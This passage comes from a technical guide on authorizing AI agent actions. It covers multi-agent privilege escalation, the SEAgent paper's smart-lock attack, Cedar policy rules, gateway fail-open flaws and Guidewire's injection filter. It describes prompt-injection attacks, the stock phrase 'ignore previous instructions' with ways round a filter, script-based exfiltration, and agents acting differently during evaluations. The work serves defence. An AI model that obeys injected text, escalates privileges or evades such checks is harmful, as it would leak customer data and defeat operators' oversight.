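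Several controls limited the possible harm. The incident agent could write only Slack messages and new documents, and it couldn't edit or delete anything or contact outside services. Employees could see the request in Slack, and the company's security monitoring recorded every action. A human had to review the coding agent's change before it could take effect. According to Clinton, the worst possible outcome was a proposed code change that contained a line from the production logs.

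Anthropic concluded that companies should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on assumptions about what the current model can't do. Clinton also takes the incident as evidence that such controls work even when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic has since made these requests between agents a regular part of its incident response.

Strict narrowing would have blocked the request, because the incident agent had no authority over code that it could pass on. Anthropic instead relied on a person to approve the final step. This works for a code fix, which has no effect until someone accepts it. It would work less well in the contract case, because the ticket agent would have the deal terms as soon as the contract assistant replied, before anyone reviewed the summary.

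### Blocking forbidden paths with SEAgent

SEAgent, presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), checks both which agent is calling a tool and how the request reached it. The paper begins with an attack on a simulated smart home. A user installed a web-search agent from an outside developer, and its hidden instructions told it to ask the other agents, before each search, to unlock the front door. The web-search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent did, and it opened the door. The attack also worked on two other multi-agent systems.

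SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, so its rules apply whatever the agents decide. During each round, from a user's request to the final answer, it records a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Agents carry a label for whether their source is trusted. Tools have labels for such things as how sensitive their actions are and whether their output is trusted. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a set of rules. The rule for the smart-lock attack reads, in effect:

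untrusted agent → anything → tool above low sensitivity: deny

The middle term matches any number of agents, so relaying the request through other agents doesn't get around the rule. A rule can also permit the call or require the user's approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, between 7% and 80% succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and again none succeeded against SEAgent.

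In a separate test on harmless tasks, SEAgent blocked none of those that used one or two tools and two (5.1%) of those that used three or more. Both blocked tasks used Wikipedia, which the researchers had labeled untrusted. Checking the rules took about 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

SEAgent clears the agents' context after each round, and a memory module then selects what to carry into the next one. This adds more overhead than the checks. On short tasks, the average time rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. Accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%, although it rose on the others. On longer tasks with several agents, the module cut the text the models processed by 32% in one scenario and 39% in another, with little change in running time.

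The evidence that SEAgent stops multi-agent attacks is much thinner than the 0% figures suggest. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputy attacks, so they showed only that SEAgent blocks the smart-lock example. Their longer multi-agent tests measured speed and task completion with the rules switched off.

The rule also depends on the first agent's label. The company built the ticket agent and would probably label it trusted, so the rule wouldn't stop it from going through the contract assistant. A separate rule covers untrusted outside data that leads to a sensitive action. It could catch the malicious ticket if the company labeled ticket text as untrusted outside data and the contract endpoint as a tool that makes sensitive changes.

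The company could also write a rule that denies every path from the ticket agent to the contract endpoint. But SEAgent permits any path that no rule forbids, so this rule would have the usual weakness of a blocklist.

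## Checking every request, worked through for the ticket agent

The ticket agent's role, ceiling and allowlist have no effect until a component checks them. A single model call can violate any of the three, so the policy engine needs one rule that checks them all.

### The combined rule

A model call may go ahead only if all four of these conditions hold:

```
permit  =   call_model ∈ operations(role)
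        AND endpoint ∈ allowlist(agent)
        AND session label ≤ input limit(endpoint)
        AND output label(endpoint) ≤ ceiling(agent)
```

The rule uses the session label instead of the ticket's own label because the prompt may contain anything the agent has read during the run. The output label is the higher of the session label and the label of any documents behind the endpoint. When the ticket agent has read a Confidential ticket and calls the summary endpoint, both comparisons are 2 ≤ 2, so the engine permits the call.

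Other operations need fewer checks. Reading an item involves only the role and the ceiling, while saving or posting involves only the role and the session label.

Cedar, an open-source policy language, can express the rule for model calls in a few lines:

```
permit (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"call_model",
  resource is Endpoint
)
when {
  principal.operations.contains("call_model") &&
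  principal.endpoints.contains(resource) &&
  context.session_label <= resource.input_limit &&
  context.output_label <= principal.ceiling
};
```

The `principal` values come from the agent's record and the `resource` values from the endpoint's record. The gateway supplies the `context` values with each request because plain Cedar retains nothing from earlier requests. AWS uses an extended language called Dogwood for its own agent platform, which allows decisions to also depend on earlier events in the session.

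Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. It also skips any policy that produces an error, so it is safer to put a limit inside a `permit` than in a separate `forbid`. Suppose someone registers a new endpoint and forgets to give it an input limit. When the agent calls that endpoint, the policy above produces an error and Cedar skips it, then refuses the call because no other policy permits it. If the company had instead written a broad `permit` for all model calls and a separate `forbid` for prompts above the input limit, Cedar would skip the `forbid` and allow the call.

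Cedar's designers considered refusing every request whenever any policy produced an error. They decided against it because one faulty policy could then stop an application that had worked well with a hundred others. To catch such mistakes early, Cedar can check policies against a schema, which describes the expected data. The check finds misspelled attributes and attributes that may be missing.

Another `permit`, such as one that lets all support agents call any model, could still undo the rule. An explicit denial guards against this, as it does in Google's gateway. In Cedar, the company can write a `forbid` that names the ticket agent and the contract endpoint. This `forbid` needs no conditions, so it can't produce an error.

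### Eight requests

Suppose the agent has read ticket 4127, which is Confidential, so its session label is 2. Suppose also that the company has added to the agent's record, so the allowlist now includes a backup endpoint with an input limit of Internal (1), and the role now allows posting in a support channel that anyone with Internal clearance can read.

| Request | In the role? | On the allowlist? | Labels | Decision |
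|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Confidential ticket | Yes | – | 2 ≤ 2 | Permit |
| Summarize it at the summary endpoint | Yes | Yes | In: 2 ≤ 2; out: 2 ≤ 2 | Permit |
| Open a Restricted attachment | Yes | – | 3 > 2 | Refuse (ceiling) |
| Call the contract endpoint | Yes | No | In: 2 ≤ 3; out: 3 > 2 | Refuse (allowlist and ceiling) |
| Call it after its own output label drops to Internal | Yes | No | In: 2 ≤ 3; out: 2 ≤ 2 | Refuse (allowlist only) |
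| Fall back to the backup endpoint | Yes | Yes | In: 2 > 1; out: 2 ≤ 2 | Refuse (input limit) |
| Post the summary in the Internal channel | Yes | – | 2 > 1 | Refuse (session label) |
| Delete the ticket | No | – | 2 ≤ 2 | Refuse (role) |

The contract calls pass the role check even though the role covers only requests for summaries. A prompt is free text, so the gateway can't reliably distinguish a request for a summary from a request for a contract. It can only check that the role allows the agent to call models. If the harness offered drafting as a separate tool, the role could exclude that tool by name.

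The allowlist and the ceiling both refuse the ordinary contract call, but the allowlist is still needed in case the endpoint's output label drops. Suppose the legal team replaces the past deals behind the contract endpoint with an Internal library of standard clauses, which lowers the endpoint's own output label from 3 to 1. With a Confidential prompt, the answer can still be Confidential, since max(2, 1) = 2, but the ticket agent's ceiling allows that. Only the allowlist now refuses the call. Without it, making the endpoint safer would also have opened it to the ticket agent, which could then save drafts in the contract system at thirty times the price of a summary.

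The other limits are just as necessary, because each limit depends on a fact about the request that the others don't check. If the company dropped the role check, the agent could delete the ticket, because the ticket's label is within the agent's ceiling. If the company dropped the ceiling, the agent could read the attached deal terms, because they belong to its assigned ticket. If the company stopped tracking the session label, the backup model would receive Confidential text and the Internal channel would receive the summary.

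### One call, from the harness to the network

When the agent summarizes ticket 4127, the call passes through several components:

1. The harness builds the prompt and sends it to the gateway with the agent's token and the session label.
2. The gateway verifies the token and asks the policy engine for a decision.
3. The policy engine looks up the agent's and the endpoint's records, applies the combined rule and answers "permit".
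4. The gateway adds the model provider's key and forwards the prompt.
5. The endpoint makes its own check of the caller and returns the summary.

Throughout, network rules limit which machines can connect to which. The gateway adds the key late so that a refused call never reaches the provider and costs nothing, a benefit Olivier (2026) points out when describing a similar arrangement in *Governing AI agents at the gateway with Cerbos and agentgateway*. In that demonstration, an agent that triages support tickets may use only one cheap model. Cerbos sells the policy engine, so the post is partly an advertisement, but the order of the steps is sound with any vendor's products.

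Each component can check different things:

| Component | What it can see | What happens if an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool names, arguments and everything the agent reads | The gateway still refuses unlisted endpoints, but the session label may be false |
| Gateway | The caller, the endpoint's name and sometimes the prompt | Nothing checks the allowlist, unless the network blocks the call |
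| Policy engine | The records and whatever the gateway sends | The gateway has no decision, so it must refuse |
| Endpoint | The caller, the prompt and its own documents | Any software that can reach the model behind it gets an answer |
| Network | Addresses and amounts of data, but usually not encrypted text | The agent can send data to any service on the internet |

The session label is the easiest value to falsify, because the harness both reads the tickets and reports the label. An attacker who took over the harness could report 0 after every ticket. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, and it routes every tool call through a gateway. If the company does the same, the gateway can calculate the session label from the tickets it passes to the harness and ignore the label the harness reports.

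The rules also need to be stored where the agent can't change them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the policies, the users' keys and other secrets on a separate system from the agent. The agent has no credentials for that system, so it can't rewrite its own limits even if someone manipulates it.

Gateways differ in how much of a request they inspect. According to Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, content checks in Google's Agent Gateway receive the prompt, but checks that run on request headers don't. Envoy is a widely used program for building gateways, and a sample configuration in its *External Authorization* passes on at most the first 1,024 bytes of a request. A thirty-message ticket is much longer than that, so a filter looking for account numbers would miss one near the end. The combined rule avoids this problem because it compares labels instead of searching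 the text.

The gateway must also send exactly the request that the policy engine approved. Envoy warns that a later processing step can move an approved request to a different route, which may have stricter requirements that are never checked. Silverlock proposes that the harness freeze the complete request, including its recipient and arguments, before asking for a decision. A switch from the summary endpoint to the backup would then count as a new request and need its own decision.

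### Closing the direct route to models

Suppose a developer gives the ticket agent a tool that runs short scripts to tidy up the error logs customers paste into tickets. A malicious ticket could lead the model to write a script that sends the ticket to a free public chatbot. The harness would allow the script because the agent is permitted to run scripts, and the request would bypass the gateway because the script would connect to the chatbot directly. Only a network rule could block that connection. OpenAI likewise warns that a command line combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

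Podala Narasimha's design is for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The design blocks all outgoing connections from the agent except name lookups and connections to the gateway and, typically, one model endpoint. The rule for an outside endpoint has to use its hostname because the IP addresses of such services change.

The ticket agent shouldn't have that last exception, because a direct connection to the model would skip the gateway's checks. One hostname can also serve many models, so a rule that permits the summary endpoint's host might permit the contract endpoint too. Olivier's setup suits the ticket agent better because the gateway is the agent's only way out. Name lookups also need some restriction, because a script can hide data in the names it looks up.

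Podala Narasimha also draws on an observation by Willison that Meta turned into a design rule. Serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. The ticket agent can't avoid the first two because it reads customers' messages and account details. Closing the network removes most of the third, leaving the summary field as the main way for data to get out. The design is plausible, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds.

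The harness and network checks should also be independent, so that a bug in one doesn't disable the other. In Silverlock's ledger example, the harness blocks the injected support request, and the network blocks a direct connection to the same destination.

### Why decisions made at start-up fail

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents. It wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance includes the ticket-triage scenario, in which an attacker exploits approvals that the agent cached at start-up. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners explain that a check made once can't account for what changes while the agent works.

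The ticket agent could make the same mistake with no attacker involved. Suppose its harness asks at 9:00 whether it may use the backup endpoint, which has an input limit of 1, and stores the answer for the day:

| Time | Event | Session label | Fresh check | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The run starts | 0 | 0 ≤ 1, permit | Permit |
| 9:05 | The agent reads an Internal help page | 1 | 1 ≤ 1, permit | Permit |
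| 9:10 | The agent reads a Confidential ticket | 2 | 2 > 1, refuse | Permit |

If the summary endpoint fails at 9:11, the stored answer lets the harness send the Confidential ticket to a model that may receive only Internal data. That answer was correct at 9:00. It became wrong when the agent read the ticket, even though nobody had changed the agent's record.

The agencies recommend a central policy decision for each request. *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent*, a guide from the insurance software company Guidewire, similarly tells developers to check authorization before every tool call, because authorization can change between an agent's first call and its fifth. The company running the ticket agent can reuse slow-changing values, such as an endpoint's input limit, for a few seconds, but it shouldn't reuse the decision, because that depends on the session label.

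If the company strictly followed the agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, it would set the ticket agent's ceiling to Internal, and the agent could read only 800 of the 10,000 tickets in the company's review. That could be a sensible first stage, since the agencies favour increasing access in phases. The company could raise the ceiling to Confidential once the controls had worked on those 800 tickets.

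They also suggest looking for simpler solutions to repetitive work, and the ticket agent is a good candidate. An ordinary program could fetch the ticket, make one model call and save the answer. The model would never choose a step, so a malicious ticket could corrupt the summary but couldn't cause a call to the contract endpoint. An agent is worth the extra risk only if the work varies, for instance if some summaries require searching the customer's earlier tickets.

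### When the policy engine doesn't answer

A gateway that receives no decision from the policy engine can either refuse the request, which engineers call failing closed, or let it through, which they call failing open. Envoy fails closed unless an administrator changes a setting, and Olivier's configuration also fails closed. Google Cloud's sample configurations set `failOpen: true` with a time limit of one second. If a team copied them unchanged, its gateway would let requests through unchecked whenever the policy engine took more than a second to respond.

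Attackers can exploit a gateway that is set to fail open. Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2024 23324* records a flaw in Envoy that let callers cause invalid requests to the authorization service. If the gateway was set to fail open, it let the caller through when the invalid request caused an error. Envoy has fixed the flaw, but an attacker might get the same result by overloading the policy engine.

Failing closed causes little disruption here. A policy engine that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and employees can read the tickets themselves during that time. If the gateway failed open, the agent would run for those 43 minutes without an allowlist or any label checks on its model calls.

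The check should also refuse every request when there are no policies. In AWS's agent platform, a policy engine with no policies denies everything, so a faulty update that deleted all the policies would block the ticket agent's requests instead of allowing them all.

The policy engine can also fail halfway through a task, after the model has written the summary but before the harness has saved it. The harness should then show the employee an error and request a new policy decision before it tries again. Guidewire's *Securing Agents on the Merlin Platform* similarly advises developers to return a safe error and never a partial or unchecked answer.

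### What to log

An investigator should be able to reconstruct each decision from the log alone. For the refused contract call, the gateway could write this record:

```
time:           10:30:07
run:            7f3a  (summarize ticket 4127)
agent:          support/ticket-agent, record version 7
acting for:     nobody (assigned by queue)
operation:      call_model
requested:      contract
answered by:    none
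session label:  2     input limit:  3
output label:   3     ceiling:      2
decision:       refuse (allowlist, ceiling)
enforced by:    gateway
```

The record includes the compared values because the policy engine may not give a reason for a refusal. When no policy permits a request, Cedar returns "deny" with an empty list of deciding policies, so the gateway has to work out from the values which of the four conditions failed. The record also has separate "requested" and "answered by" entries to show when a backup answered.

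OpenAI's minimum list is similar, ranging from who started the task to what changed as a result. Silverlock adds that the log should distinguish reads from changes, since an agent that has read ten thousand records poses a very different risk from one that has modified them. The company should log permitted calls as well as refusals, because leaks happen through calls the gateway permitted.

The record contains the ticket's number but not its text. If it included the prompt, the log would become a second store of Confidential data that many engineers can search. Guidewire's platform removes 18 types of sensitive data from its operational logs, but custom fields don't go through the same process. A developer who added the summary to a log entry for debugging could therefore copy a customer's details into a dashboard.

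The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The company should also compare logs from different components. If the network log shows a connection to a model provider and the gateway log has no matching decision, something has bypassed the gateway. Envoy counts the requests it let through because the authorization service failed and those it didn't check because someone had disabled the check. Both counts should stay at zero on the ticket agent's route.

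The agent needs a much shorter explanation than the one written to the log. In Olivier's demonstration, an agent requests a $9,000 refund when its limit is $50. The policy engine returns the reason for the refusal, and the agent tells the customer that the request needs escalation, which is more useful than a silent failure. When a file is withheld, "Attachment unavailable" would be enough. The explanation shouldn't name the file, because the agent might repeat the name in the summary.

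### Guidewire's claim-summarizing agent

Guidewire's guide describes an agent, much like the ticket agent, that summarizes insurance claims from letters, medical reports, staff notes and uploaded files, and recommends what to do next. Guidewire calls this the highest-risk type of agent on its platform because outsiders write much of what it reads.

The platform refuses all tools by default and checks each call's arguments against a developer-defined format. The agent acts as the employee who started it, which limits it to that employee's data. Guidewire's guidance does not describe an equivalent of the ceiling or the endpoint allowlist. Without a separate ceiling, an employee with broad access passes that access to the agent.

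To protect personal data, the platform can mask text that matches known patterns, such as phone and card numbers. By default it masks only what the model returns, so developers have to turn on masking for what they send to the model. The patterns can't match names, addresses or medical histories. A classification label would cover the whole medical report, whatever its wording.

The guide's defences against prompt injection are weaker than they look. Its sample code searches each document for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but misses "ignore all previous instructions" because the pattern allows only one word between "ignore" and "instructions". The filter also misses "i-g-n-o-r-e", which a comment in the code says it catches, because the code turns the hyphens into spaces and the spaced-out letters don't match the pattern. When the filter finds a match, the code logs the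 attack as "neutralized" but still sends the sentence to the model. These errors support Guidewire's recommendation to use several layers of defence rather than rely on this filter alone.

The approval step has a more serious flaw. The sample code asks for a person's approval in either of two cases:

- the model recommends settling the claim
- the model's estimate of the cost is above a threshold

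Both values come from the model, which has just read the untrusted documents. A hidden instruction could make it recommend closing a claim and estimate the cost at zero, and the code would then proceed without approval. Guidewire's own design questions call for approval of any action that modifies a record, which closing a claim presumably does. A safer version would require that approval and take the cost from the insurer's records.

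Guidewire is unusually clear about responsibility for each control, listing whether the platform always runs it and what the customer has to add. For example, customers must build human approval themselves. A company that buys a ticket agent should ask its vendor for a similar list, since each side may otherwise assume the other is checking the session label.

### Tests before deployment

The company should first test the limits by replacing the language model with a script that outputs every forbidden call. A real model may decline to call the contract endpoint, and the test would then pass even if the gateway were broken. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations. Using a script follows Podala Narasimha's assumption that the attacker already controls the agent.

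| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Replay the eight requests | Two permits and six refusals, each for the reason in the table |
| Request another customer's ticket | The role check refuses |
| Connect from the agent's machine directly to the contract endpoint and an outside model | Both connections fail |
| Stop the policy engine, then restart it with a long delay | Every call fails and the employee sees an error |
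| Lower the ceiling to Internal during a run | The agent can't open another Confidential ticket |
| Submit a ticket too long for the summary endpoint | No text goes to a model with a lower input limit |
| Report a session label of 0 after reading a Confidential ticket | The gateway uses its own value of 2 |

The replay has to include the contract call with the lower output label. The ordinary contract call is a poor test of the allowlist, because the ceiling would refuse it even if the allowlist were empty or switched off. The replay also needs the two permitted requests, since a gateway that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

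The company can then put the real model back and run it on old tickets in a dry-run mode, which AWS calls `LOG_ONLY`. This shows which legitimate requests the rules would block. After switching to enforcement, the company has to repeat the refusal tests, because the rules have not yet blocked a real call. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new environment.

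### What a permitted summary can still do

Suppose a customer adds a line to ticket 4127 saying that an employee promised a full refund on Tuesday and that the summary must begin with this. The agent reads its assigned ticket, calls the summary endpoint and saves the result. All three operations pass every check, and the employee who opens the ticket sees a promise that nobody made. A summary can also do harm by leaving out the customer's remark that the device overheated, because the employee may then treat a safety problem as a late delivery.

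Guidewire has the model cite a source for each factual claim and then compares the claim with the insurer's data. It suggests blocking summaries that score below about 70% for accuracy and adding a warning to those below about 90%. A serious error can still get past these thresholds. If the score were the share of correct claims, a summary with nineteen correct facts and one invented refund would score 95% and appear without a warning.

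For the ticket agent, checking who wrote the source message would work better. The harness could require every promise in a summary to cite a message, and the ticket system can verify that message's author. A refund promise that cites the customer's own message would then get a warning. This check wouldn't catch omissions, so the employee still needs to see the original messages beside the summary.

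A manipulated summary can also leak data without breaking a label rule. Ticket 4127 might contain a private staff note to offer 20% off if the customer threatens to leave. The note and the summary are both Confidential, so the comparison is 2 ≤ 2 and the gateway lets the agent save the note's contents in the summary. If customers can read the summaries of their own tickets, this customer learns how to get the discount. The company should either show summaries only to employees or keep staff notes out of what the agent reads.

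In OpenAI's terms, the agent's maximum completed effect is a saved summary, because an employee decides what happens next. That maximum could change without any edit to the agent's record. If the company later built a program that read the summaries and automatically paid refunds under $50, a customer could get money by writing a false sentence in a ticket.
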